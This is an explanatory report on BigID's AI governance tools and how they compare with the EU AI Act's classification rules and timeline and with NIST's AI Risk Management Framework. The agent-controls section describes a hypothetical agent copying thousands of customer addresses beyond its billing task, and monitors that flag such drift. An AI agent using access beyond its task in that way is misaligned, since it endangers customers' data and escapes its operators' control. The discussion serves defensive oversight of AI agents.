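# BigID's AI governance tools and the EU AI Act

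## What BigID sells and what the EU AI Act regulates

BigID is a New York software company whose products search an organisation's computer systems for sensitive data and label what they find. Since 2024 it has extended that software to artificial intelligence (AI), and it now sells tools that list a company's AI models, trace the data those models use and score the risks. BigID markets the tools as help with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nearly all public information about the tools comes from BigID's press releases and web pages, so a buyer would need to compare the company's wording with the text of the law. That text changed in July 2026, when an amending regulation postponed the Act's most demanding requirements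 by a year or more.

### The company and its AI products

Dimitri Sirota and Nimrod Vax founded BigID in 2016, and the company now lists Sirota as chief executive and Vax as chief product officer. The business grew out of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people rights over the personal data that companies hold about them, including the right to have it deleted. A company can honour a deletion request only if it knows where the data is. Finding it is difficult because, according to Sacra's investor profile *BigID*, personal data includes inferred indicators as well as the names and email addresses that customers type in. LaCasse, in *BigID's LLM-based BigAI seeks to automate data security, risk management*, still described the company to privacy professionals as a "data discovery and classification provider".

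Figures for BigID's size come from outside the company and differ slightly. Sacra puts 2023 revenue at $90 million. Boldstart, the venture firm that co-led the seed round, reports a valuation of $1.25 billion at the close of the Series D round. The data aggregator startupim dates the last part of that round to April 2021 and lists another $60 million raised in March 2024. It puts the total raised at $306 million, while Sacra gives $319 million.

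The move into AI began with BigID's *Pioneering the Future of AI Data Security with Comprehensive Autodiscovery Capabilities* (2024), a press release that extended the software's automatic discovery to AI models. The main launches since then are these:

- 6 August 2024: AI asset discovery, a catalogue of models on platforms such as Azure OpenAI and Hugging Face.
- 29 April 2025: AI Data Lineage, with which BigID (2025) promises to show how models access and use data.
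- Spring 2025: AI Privacy Risk Posture Management, a set of automated privacy assessments, in Help Net Security's *BigID unveils AI Privacy Risk Posture Management*.
- 16 June 2025: Vendor AI Assessment, which BigID (2025) aims at suppliers' use of AI.
- 5 August 2025: WatchTower for AI and Data, a set of risk dashboards from BigID (2025).
- 6 August 2025: Shadow AI Discovery, a search by BigID (2025) for models in use without approval.
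- Undated, probably 2025: AI TRiSM, in which BigID bundles data checks, risk assessment and security monitoring.
- August 2026 (exact day unconfirmed): access control and activity monitoring for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

TRiSM stands for trust, risk and security management. *What is AI TRiSM?*, by Gomstyn and Jonker, credits the term to the analyst firm Gartner, so BigID named its bundle after an existing product category. The 2025 date for the AI TRiSM release is a guess based on thin evidence. In the release, BigID introduces itself in exactly the words it used on 6 August 2025, which differ slightly from those it used the day before.

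BigID has used the AI Act in its sales pitch from the start, offering the 2024 discovery feature as a way to "get ahead of regulations like the EU AI Act". The feature catalogues models, datasets, files and vector databases (stores of content in a numerical form that a model can search), but most of the Act's duties do not attach to these items.

### AI systems, providers and deployers

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. They may adapt after deployment but don't have to. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes clear that much software falls outside this definition, including some that makes automated decisions.

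A model is usually only part of such a system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but those rules bind the companies that supply the models. For everyone else, the Act mainly governs what they build with a model or use it for. A company might rent one language model and run it inside two tools, one that drafts marketing copy and one that ranks job applicants. A catalogue of models would show one entry, but under the Act the tools are two AI systems with very different legal positions. Conversely, Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating several small models or agents as one system when they combine to influence a sensitive decision.

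The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer, and the software's maker is the provider. A bank that builds its own is both. Under Article 2, the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

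A deployer can take on a provider's obligations after buying an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out three ways this can happen under Article 25(1). The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify such a system, or give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The last is easy to do by accident. An HR department that starts using a general chatbot to screen job applications may have become a provider without buying or building anything new.

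### Risk tiers and the meaning of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful but subject to the Act's heaviest duties, including a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated, apart from a general duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

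Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability that harm will occur, combined with the severity of that harm. The harm is chiefly to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. BigID offers to measure a different quantity with AI TRiSM, "exposure across infrastructure, data, usage, and vendors".

Legislators did most of the weighing of probability and severity in advance by listing the uses they considered dangerous, so a company does not work these out to find its tier. Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for amending the list, and only one concerns the nature and amount of data a system processes. Others include how far people depend on the outcome, whether a human can override it, and how easily it can be reversed. Sensitive data alone therefore does not make a system high-risk. A tool that searches payroll files handles very private information and may well stay outside the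 high-risk tier. Exam scoring is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use, even though a program that does it may hold little more than names and answers.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording now in force.

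One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I (such as those on toys and medical devices), or if the system is itself such a product. In either case, that law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The July 2026 amendments narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act also largely stopped applying directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules instead.

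The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services such as credit. This is probably the relevant route for the business software that a data-scanning product is likely to encounter.

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the label. Under Article 6(3) it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

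- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

However, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. Data classification, the labelling of data by what it contains, can show that personal data flows into a system, but finding out whether the system uses that data to evaluate anyone requires looking at what the system does.

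A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council rejected that proposal and agreed on a simplified procedure instead.

The test depends entirely on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designs and describes it. Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials". Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service while encouraging them in its marketing. The provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission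 published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline.

A program that sorts CVs, for example, is an AI system if it infers a ranking from the applications. Its intended purpose is recruitment, because that is what its maker sells it for. Annex I does not apply because the program is not part of a regulated product, but recruitment is on the Annex III list. The maker might argue that sorting is only preparatory work before a recruiter decides, but that argument almost certainly fails because ranking candidates from their personal data is profiling. Very little of this reasoning depends on which model the program runs or where its files are stored.

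### What applies in December 2026

BigID launched most of its AI tools while 2 August 2026 was still the start date for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, and any compliance calendar from before then is likely to be wrong about high-risk systems. With the amendments included, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows:

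| Start date | Rules | Applicable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions; AI literacy | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for the rules already applicable | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content | Yes |
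| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III | No |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems under Annex I | No |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. It covers both the classification rules and the duties that follow from them, so a provider does not yet have to document why its system is not high-risk.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has commissioned and published in its Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. No software vendor can yet base its checks for high-risk systems on a complete set of standards.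 The Commission had proposed making the new start date depend on when standards and other compliance tools became available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

Some high-risk systems will be exempt even then. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant start date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas and Cooley both read this as a rule about types of system, meaning that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can go on selling identical ones. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk regime until its design changes significantly. Deployers will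 need to know when each system first went on sale and what has changed since. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The Omnibus did not change that deadline.

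## How BigID finds AI systems, traces their data and controls access

BigID's AI tools first look for models and agents, then label the data those systems can reach, link the two in a graph and offer ways to restrict access. Mistakes in early steps carry into later ones: if the search misses a model, the graph will not contain it, and rules that depend on the graph will not cover it.

### Building the AI inventory

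An AI inventory starts with connectors, which are pieces of software that log in to another system and read its contents. A connector to a managed AI service, where a cloud company runs the models, can list the models in a customer's account and check their training data for sensitive information. In its August 2024 release, BigID offered this for Azure OpenAI, OpenAI and Hugging Face and promised four more platforms by the end of the year. At least one was late, as BigID (2025) announced support for Google's Vertex AI in April 2025. The company's undated connector list, BigID's *Connect to all your Data and AI*, was online by March 2026 and contains mixed evidence about the rest.

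| Platform | Planned for | In the connector list |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI | Third quarter of 2024 | Only Azure OpenAI appears |
| Google Vertex AI | Third quarter of 2024 | Yes, as an AI system |
| AWS Bedrock | Fourth quarter of 2024 | No |
| Databricks | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Yes, but as a source of structured data |

Amazon SageMaker and MongoDB's Atlas Vector Search bring the total under "AI Systems" to six. BigID advertises scanning AI training data in Databricks, but it is less clear that the connector catalogues the models there. BigID may have added Bedrock support since March, or may list it under another product name. The rival data-governance company Collibra has a longer list. Its *About integrating AI models and agents* includes Bedrock, Anthropic, SAP AI Core and Snowflake Cortex, none of which is among BigID's six. A buyer who runs models on one of those platforms would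 need to ask BigID about support for it. *What To Know When Evaluating Sensitive Data Discovery And Classification Solutions*, from the analyst firm Forrester, recommends asking any vendor in this market how it handles unsupported sources, because a custom connector may require paid professional services.

Connectors to AI services find only the models that a company runs through those services. For shadow AI, the tools in use without approval, the software has to look for traces elsewhere. BigID, in *Detecting Shadow AI with BigID*, describes three such searches:

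- It scans file stores and databases for model files, such as those made with the programming frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow.
- It searches company email for sign-up messages and usage notices from services such as OpenAI, Claude and DeepSeek.
- It reads source code for calls to outside AI services and for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach them.

The software then adds what it finds to the inventory. BigID's product brief *Shadow AI Discovery* (2025) says the software also links each model to the data it uses and the people responsible for it.

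These traces are weaker evidence of AI use than an inventory entry might suggest. A model file may be a forgotten download that nobody runs. A sign-up email proves only that someone opened an account, and an API key in old code may have expired. Someone has to follow up each finding to learn whether the company is using an AI system.

The searches will also miss some AI systems, although the brief promises "no blind spots". An employee who opens a ChatGPT account with a private email address leaves no sign-up message in the company's mail. BigID advertises its connections as "agentless", meaning customers install no software on the machines it scans. The searches would therefore probably also miss a model on a laptop that no connector reads.

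AI inside a supplier's product is even harder to find. Suppose a payroll supplier adds a feature that predicts which employees will resign. The model runs on the supplier's servers, so the customer has no model file, API key or sign-up email to find. BigID has connectors for business applications such as Workday and Salesforce, but reading the records in an application does not necessarily show what the supplier's models do with them.

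### Classifying the data

After the software finds a data source, it labels the contents. BigID's *Classifiers*, part of a hands-on training guide, lists three types of classifier, and the company's web page *BigID Responsible AI* explains the related machine learning.

The oldest method is pattern matching with regular expressions, which describe the format of a piece of text. A US Social Security number, for example, is three digits, then two, then four. Many order numbers have the same format, so pattern matching produces false positives. BigID has a model that learns from the metadata of earlier correct and incorrect matches and adjusts new results. The model works only on structured data, meaning tables with rows and columns, so it does not correct results from contracts, chat messages or PDFs.

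Names and places have no fixed format, so BigID finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained language model picks out words that refer to people, locations and so on. The model relies on context to tell Paris the city from Paris the employee, and short notes full of abbreviations provide little of it. The third type of classifier compares whole files with a set of examples to identify what kind of document each one is.

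BigID also groups similar items without any labelled examples. To compare two columns in a database, the software turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the column, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. If no entry is negative, the result lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same proportions). BigID does not explain on that page what its vectors measure, so this example uses invented ones that record the shares of digits, punctuation and letters in a column. Two columns of phone numbers at (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have a similarity of 0.99. A column of surnames at (0, 0.05, 0.95) has a similarity of about 0.01 to either. But hyphenated card numbers, at roughly (0.84, 0.16, 0),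 would also score above 0.99 against both phone columns, so a working product needs much more detailed vectors. BigID uses the method to group columns of the same kind and to find near-duplicate datasets.

Reading every file in a large company takes a long time, so BigID's HyperScan uses metadata such as a file's path, owner and extension to predict whether it contains sensitive data. A payroll spreadsheet is easy to identify this way if it is in a folder called "payroll", but a list of patients saved as "notes_final" in a marketing folder is hard to identify. A customer that relies on the predictions to decide what to scan could leave that list unread.

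BigID switches off all its AI features by default. Two customers with the same licence may therefore get quite different results, and a demonstration with everything enabled may not match what a company later runs. Customers can let HyperScan and the false-positive model learn from their metadata, and the tuned models stay in the customer's environment. An optional feature built on OpenAI's GPT models suggests column labels from the customer's glossary of business terms, and staff can edit the suggestions.

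DataHub, a data catalogue developed outside BigID, can import BigID's results. According to DataHub's connector documentation, a finding for a database column includes the classifier that matched, the number of matches, and a confidence rank of high, medium or low. For example, a column called "customer_ref" might have the label for Social Security numbers, with 4,000 matches and medium confidence. DataHub converts the ranks to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 so that users can set a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep only the high-confidence findings, while the default of zero keeps all findings.

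Those figures rank findings, and 0.75 should not be read as a 75% chance of being right. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains that a comparable Microsoft product bases its three levels on supporting evidence, such as the words "Social Security Number" near a matching number. BigID's ranks may work similarly, but they could equally rest on something else.

If users remove a wrong label in BigID, the DataHub connector does not delete the copy it has already added to an existing dataset, so someone has to remove it by hand. By default, the connector also leaves out findings from unstructured sources, a category that includes AI models in DataHub.

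### Independent evidence on accuracy

The best-known outside test of BigID's classification is a 2024 competition run by Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. Around 20 companies applied. Intuit's security team created more than 40,000 synthetic records of unstructured data, gave entrants half of them for training and used the rest for evaluation. BigID won with a weighted precision and recall score of 96.5% across 36 types of data. CTech's article on the competition, *BigID is the winner of Intuit's Data Classification challenge* (2024), is labeled "Sponsored Content", though it quotes Intuit's staff on the result.

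Precision is the share of the software's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the sensitive items present that it finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A combined score doesn't separate missed records from false alarms, and missed records matter more to a company trying to keep health records out of a training set. If recall were 96.5%, the software would miss 35,000 of every million sensitive items. Entrants could also train on about 20,000 records from the test's own dataset, which makes the task easier than a first scan of a company's old file shares. Forrester reports that vendors commonly claim accuracy rates of 95% or more, and it tells buyers to run a trial on their own data.

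Forrester's evaluation of ten vendors in the second quarter of 2026 is more recent and broader. BigID says it was one of three "Leaders" and received the top score on 11 of 22 criteria. Seven of those 11 were for the current product, and they included cloud coverage, integrations and "tuning to improve accuracy". BigID's announcement does not give its scores on the other eight current-product criteria. The scores are relative, so a 5 means that a vendor is superior to the others evaluated and does not correspond to any error rate.

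BigID's two summaries of the evaluation differ on how the score is weighted. The announcement says that innovation and roadmap make up 45% of the total score, whereas *The Foundation of AI Security Just Got Independent Validation* gives them weights of 25% and 20% within the strategy category alone. Forrester's original is a better source for anyone relying on the ranking.

Intuit tested text labelling, and Forrester compared products for finding and classifying sensitive data. There appears to be no public independent test of how many AI models, agents or embedded AI features BigID finds. A buyer could run a small test during a trial by planting a few model files, API keys and test agents in different places and counting how many appear in the inventory.

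### Tracing data from source to model

Data lineage connects the inventory to the classified data. It can be pictured as a graph in which datasets, models and applications are points, and arrows show how data moves between them. For example, a customer database might feed a training file used to fine-tune a model that answers questions in a support chatbot. If the software has labelled a column in the database as health information, a user can follow the arrows forward to see which models might have been trained on it, or backward from the chatbot to find its sources.

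In its launch announcement for AI Data Lineage, BigID says the product shows data moving "from ingestion to inference" (when a finished model produces answers). It gives Amazon S3 and Snowflake as examples of data sources, and ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of outside models. On its current AI governance page, BigID says this view also covers prompts and retrieval, in which a model looks up company documents before it answers.

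An arrow in such a graph could mean that a model can read a table, that it has read it, or that it was trained on the data. A permission setting shows the first and an access log shows the second, but to establish the third, one would want the record of the training run. BigID does not explain in its launch announcement which kind of evidence it uses for each link. A buyer should ask, because the answer affects how to respond. If the link is only a permission, closing the access may be enough. If the model has already trained on the data, deleting the source file will not remove the information from the model.

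The graph leaves out anything that discovery misses. If an analyst exports a table to a system with no connector, edits it there and uploads the result under a new name, the graph may not link the new file to the original table, although near-duplicate detection could help if the copy has not changed much. With an outside model such as ChatGPT, a customer can at best trace the data it sends, and cannot see what OpenAI trained the model on.

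Even a complete graph would leave out an AI system's intended purpose. An arrow from employee records to a language model looks the same whether the model writes holiday reminders or chooses people for redundancy, so someone who knows the purpose has to add it.

### Restricting access and cleaning data

BigID's homepage, *Connect the dots in Data & AI*, shows how users can fix a problem the software finds. In the example, an AI agent can read two files with restricted data, a payment card log and a PDF of Social Security numbers, and one of them is also open to anyone outside the company who has the link. Users can click a button to revoke the open access, send the problem to the data's owner or open a ticket, and BigID keeps a record of the steps. For shadow AI, the product brief lists alerts, labels and restricted access as responses.

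Some controls depend on another company's software. With Databricks, BigID passes its labels and rules to Unity Catalog, the part of Databricks that manages permissions, which then hides columns or rows from users who should not see them. If BigID's classifier misses a column of diagnoses, a rule that masks health data will leave that column visible. If it mistakes order numbers for Social Security numbers, analysts lose access to data they need.

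Cleaning data before a model uses it avoids having to remove it later. In a post on Amazon SageMaker, BigID describes finding and cleaning sensitive data so that it does not enter fine-tuned models or vector databases. Revoking access afterwards prevents further reading but does not remove copies already made.

Prompt rules cover what employees type or paste into AI tools. BigID advertises controls on sensitive prompts and "response guardrails" on the tools' answers. In March 2026 it combined access rules, activity monitoring and data loss prevention (which tries to stop sensitive data from leaving a company) in a package for employees' use of tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT (BigID, 2026). Such controls have to sit between the employee and the model, so they can't inspect a prompt typed into a private phone. They also depend on the same classifiers to recognise confidential free text.

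### Controls for AI agents

AI agents complicate access control because they choose their own steps. According to an article on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, agents inherit permissions through service accounts (accounts that belong to software), APIs and credentials embedded in code, rather than logging in as people do. An access log may therefore show only the name of an account that several programs share. The article may not be independent of BigID, because it uses the same abbreviation, AAM, as the company's *A Practical Guide to Agent Access Management (AAM)* (2026).

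BigID added agent controls in two stages. The release of 25 March 2026, reproduced in ChannelDrive's *BigID Extends Data Access Governance to AI Agents*, covers finding agents, listing the data they can reach and monitoring what they do with it. The software also compares the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. An agent that can read 50 databases but has opened only three may not need access to the other 47, though one of them could be for a job that runs once a year.

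On 4 August, BigID (2026) announced two more capabilities. Agentic Access Control limits the data an agent can access according to its sensitivity, and changes the agent's permissions as its task changes. Intent-Based Activity Monitoring determines what the agent is meant to do and compares its behaviour with that purpose. Suppose an agent that can read the whole customer database is asked to answer one customer's billing question. If it starts copying thousands of addresses, ordinary access control would allow this, but the monitor should flag it.

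The release claims coverage of "every AI app, agent, and data environment", which is hard to reconcile with the six AI systems in the connector list a few months earlier. It also says the monitor "flags" a departure from the task, which is weaker than blocking it because an agent could quickly copy a lot of data before anyone reads the alert. BigID's guide places automatic enforcement at the top of its five-level maturity scale, but automation makes labelling errors more serious. A false positive could halt a legitimate process with no human check, and a false negative could leave sensitive records open.

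Monitoring intent also requires a specific statement of that intent. The software can check an agent's actions against "summarise these 40 applications", but "help the HR team" would permit almost anything. A specific task description is the closest thing in BigID's AI tools to a record of what an AI system is for. But the monitor would have no basis for flagging an agent that stays within its stated task, even if the company should have assessed that task as high-risk.

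## How BigID scores AI risk and applies the NIST framework

After BigID's software has listed a company's AI models and labelled their data, it helps staff decide which problems to deal with first. The software calculates risk scores automatically, and staff fill in assessment forms with help from the scan results. BigID presents the scores and assessments as a way to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The scores mostly describe data and access to it, while the framework also covers how well an AI system works and how it affects people.

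### What goes into the risk score

BigID's AI governance page lists six factors behind its AI risk score: data sensitivity, access, usage, policy violations, exposure and compliance impact. The page does not define them, but most are easy to guess. For a model that reads a customer database, sensitivity would depend on what the database contains, access on who can open it, and exposure on whether it is open to people who don't need it. "Compliance impact" is less clear and could mean the size of a possible fine or the number of laws that apply.

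BigID gives other lists of risk factors elsewhere. In a post on AI TRiSM, BigID says it scores models on "behavior, exposure, and access patterns". BigID's *Supercharge Your Security with Simple, Speedy Data Security & Risk Posture Reporting* (2023) announced an earlier risk report for data, which covered sensitivity, volume, location and accessibility. These may be separate scores for separate products, or loose descriptions of the same score. None of the lists includes the AI system's purpose.

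According to DataHub's documentation, its connector imports BigID's risk score for datasets as a number from 0 to 100. BigID may or may not use the same scale for models and agents. Neither company gives a formula or weights in these descriptions.

The weights can decide which item comes first. Take a simple weighted average of two factors, each marked from 0 to 100:

score = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × exposure

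In a hypothetical example, one dataset has a sensitivity of 90 and an exposure of 20, and another has 40 and 80. If sensitivity has a weight of 0.7 and exposure 0.3, the first scores 69 and the second 52. If the weights are swapped, the first scores 41 and the second 68, so the order reverses. BigID may combine its factors differently, but without the weights, a buyer can't tell why one item outranks another. BigID says teams can configure its Data Risk Scoring App but doesn't say whether they can change the weights. If they can, the same score could mean different things at different companies.

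Google Cloud explains its comparable tool in more detail. It lists the signals behind each data risk level, including data sensitivity and the presence of access controls, and shows how they combine for tables in its BigQuery database service. Data the tool fails to scan is rated "Unknown". A buyer could ask BigID for the same information, including how it scores unscanned items, since a low score would make them look safe when their risk is unknown.

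### From template to report

BigID supplies templates for two main kinds of assessment. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a GDPR requirement for processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. It has to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. BigID's AI assessments cover training data, prompts, model use, access and compliance. (The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is a separate document.)

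The current workflow dates from late 2024. *BigID Redefines Privacy Operations with AI Automation* (BigDATAwire, 2024), a reprinted BigID press release, announced the new assessments and a risk register. *BigID drops compliance-ready AI risk solution* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 22 April 2025 that AI Privacy Risk Posture Management added templates that collect some evidence automatically.

Suppose a company wants to train a support chatbot on old customer emails. A privacy officer first picks a template, which the company can adapt by region, team, regulation or use case, according to BigID's *Privacy Impact Assessment Automation*. The software then fills in the information it already has, such as where the emails are, who owns them and what personal data they contain. It also links the assessment to the company's record of processing activities (RoPA), another document that the GDPR requires.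 The scan might reveal that some customers mentioned illnesses when asking for refunds, which the project team may not have known.

Other answers have to come from people. A scan can show that the company holds ten years of emails, but not whether the chatbot needs more than the last year's. This question of necessity is often the hardest part of a DPIA. BigID's product still includes questionnaires, although the company contrasts it with "static questionnaires". *Customer Zero Chronicles*, BigID's account of using the workflow on itself, describes "dynamic" ones that adapt to context. BigID found that its teams had spent much of their time collecting information instead of assessing risk, and that departments interpreted the same templates differently. It reports that linking assessments to discovered data improved accuracy, but gives no figures.

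Answers that involve AI use, sensitive data, data transfers or "rights impact" can trigger a follow-up assessment or an extra approval, according to BigID. The company then scores and tracks risks in what Help Net Security calls a "centralized Privacy Risk Register". BigID's 2024 release also includes a matrix that plots impact against probability. The matrix is closer to the AI Act's definition of risk than the six-factor score is, although the release doesn't specify whether "impact" means harm to people or to the company.

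For the chatbot, the register might contain an entry about health details in the training data. The privacy officer assigns someone to remove them, and the software tracks whether that person has finished. The company can then export evidence for an auditor or regulator, showing who reviewed the risk and what they did about it. However, a closed task does not prove that the emails no longer contain health details. A second scan would help, but the same classifier is likely to miss the same details again.

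### Assessing suppliers' AI

Vendor AI Assessment applies a similar process to AI in products that a company buys. It extends a vendor management tool that BigID introduced in 2024. BigID's *Understand Third-Party AI Usage. Safeguard Sensitive Data* says the assessment covers the types of model a supplier uses, their purpose, the data they can access, and whether the supplier trains models on the customer's data. BigID then gives the supplier a risk score based on "transparency, explainability, and data practices".

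It is less clear where the information comes from. The launch release, BigDATAwire's *BigID Introduces 1st Data-Driven Assessment for AI Governance and Third-Party AI Use* (2025), contrasts the product with tools that "rely on static surveys" and promises to discover deployed models. But BigID's *Uncovering the AI Risk Hiding in Your Third-Party Ecosystem* says that most vendors do not disclose which models they use, and that BigID helps customers "ask the right questions, gather evidence". Since a customer's scanner can rarely reach a supplier's model, much of the information probably comes from the supplier's answers, contracts and public documentation. A buyer could ask for a completed assessment that marks the source of each answer.

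A score based on transparency also rewards suppliers for disclosure, whatever their product does. A recruitment-software company that documents its model thoroughly and never trains on customer data might score better than a spelling-checker company that reveals nothing about its model, even though the recruitment software is high-risk under the Act.

### A hiring tool and a search assistant

The same mismatch can affect a company's own systems. A hypothetical hospital group has two. One ranks applicants for office jobs. The other helps records staff find documents in patient files. It only returns passages of text and does not recommend treatment or decide who receives care.

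| | Applicant-ranking tool | Search assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Work history, qualifications, test results | Diagnoses, prescriptions, doctors' letters |
| People with access | Five recruiters | 300 records staff |
| What depends on the output | Whether someone gets an interview | How quickly an employee finds a document |
| Likely place in a ranking by data sensitivity and access | Lower | Higher |
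| Position under the EU AI Act | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk |

The hiring tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and the tool profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption. Annex III doesn't cover the search assistant as long as staff use it only to find documents. It would cover the assistant if the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, even though the patient files, and so the sensitivity of the data, would be the same.

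A security team has good reason to put the search assistant first, because a leak of patient files could harm thousands of people and the GDPR gives health data special protection. But it would be a problem if the compliance team followed the same order and reviewed the hiring tool last.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise advises looking beyond data type, because context and the people affected can also raise the risk. In one of its examples, a company groups together customers who have bought a cane or a walker. The purchase records are ordinary data, but customers may feel vulnerable when grouped this way.

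BigID's "compliance impact" factor could move the hiring tool to the top if it accounted for the tool's category under the Act, but someone would first have to work out the category and enter it.

In BigID's defence, the score is only part of the product. On an assessment page, BigID says it records purpose as well as owner, storage, use and sharing. Reviews triggered by "rights impact" also require someone to consider the people affected. BigID does not present the score as a legal classification, so the customer has to decide that.

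This is a reasonable defence if the customer assesses every system. It is weaker if the customer uses the score to choose which systems to assess, because they might never fill in the form that records the hiring tool's purpose. A simple fix is to send every system with a purpose in an Annex III area to legal review, whatever its score.

### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, and describes it in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* as a guide for voluntary use. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

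- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- outputs that people can explain and interpret
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

BigID's established business covers privacy and much of security.

The framework applies to any use of AI and has no equivalent of Annex III, so it would not label either of the hospital's systems high-risk. An organisation can instead write a profile, a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting. NIST gives hiring as an example in a slide presentation.

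The practical part of the framework, called the Core, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST treats Govern as running through the other three. NIST also recommends involving people from different disciplines and possibly from outside the organisation. BigID's *Operationalize the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* matches the company's features to each function.

| Function | What NIST asks for | What BigID offers | What people still have to do |
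|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and accountability | Policy enforcement, dashboards, monitoring of violations | Decide who is responsible and how much risk to accept |
| Map | The system's purpose, context and possible effects | AI inventory, data lineage, shadow AI search | Describe the purpose and the people affected |
| Measure | Analysis and tracking of risks | Risk scores, bias detection, compliance assessments | Test how the system performs |
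| Manage | Decisions about risks and responses to them | Redaction, access controls, incident playbooks, remediation | Decide whether to use the system at all |

BigID's features match the framework most closely under Manage, where restricting access and removing data are real responses to a risk. The match under Map is only partial. BigID's *Governing AI Risk with the NIST AI RMF* correctly describes Map as covering stakeholders, intended uses and possible misuses, but the feature it offers is data discovery and classification, which would help only with identifying data sources. For the hiring tool, an inventory entry and a lineage graph would show which applicant records the model uses, but not that a rejected applicant has no way to appeal.

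### Are there any "NIST AI RMF metrics"?

Under Measure, BigID promises risk scoring, bias detection and assessments "in line with NIST AI RMF metrics". NIST does not prescribe any metrics. Its *Measure*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, asks organisations to choose their own, starting with the most significant risks they have identified, and to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. One reason may be what NIST describes as a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness.

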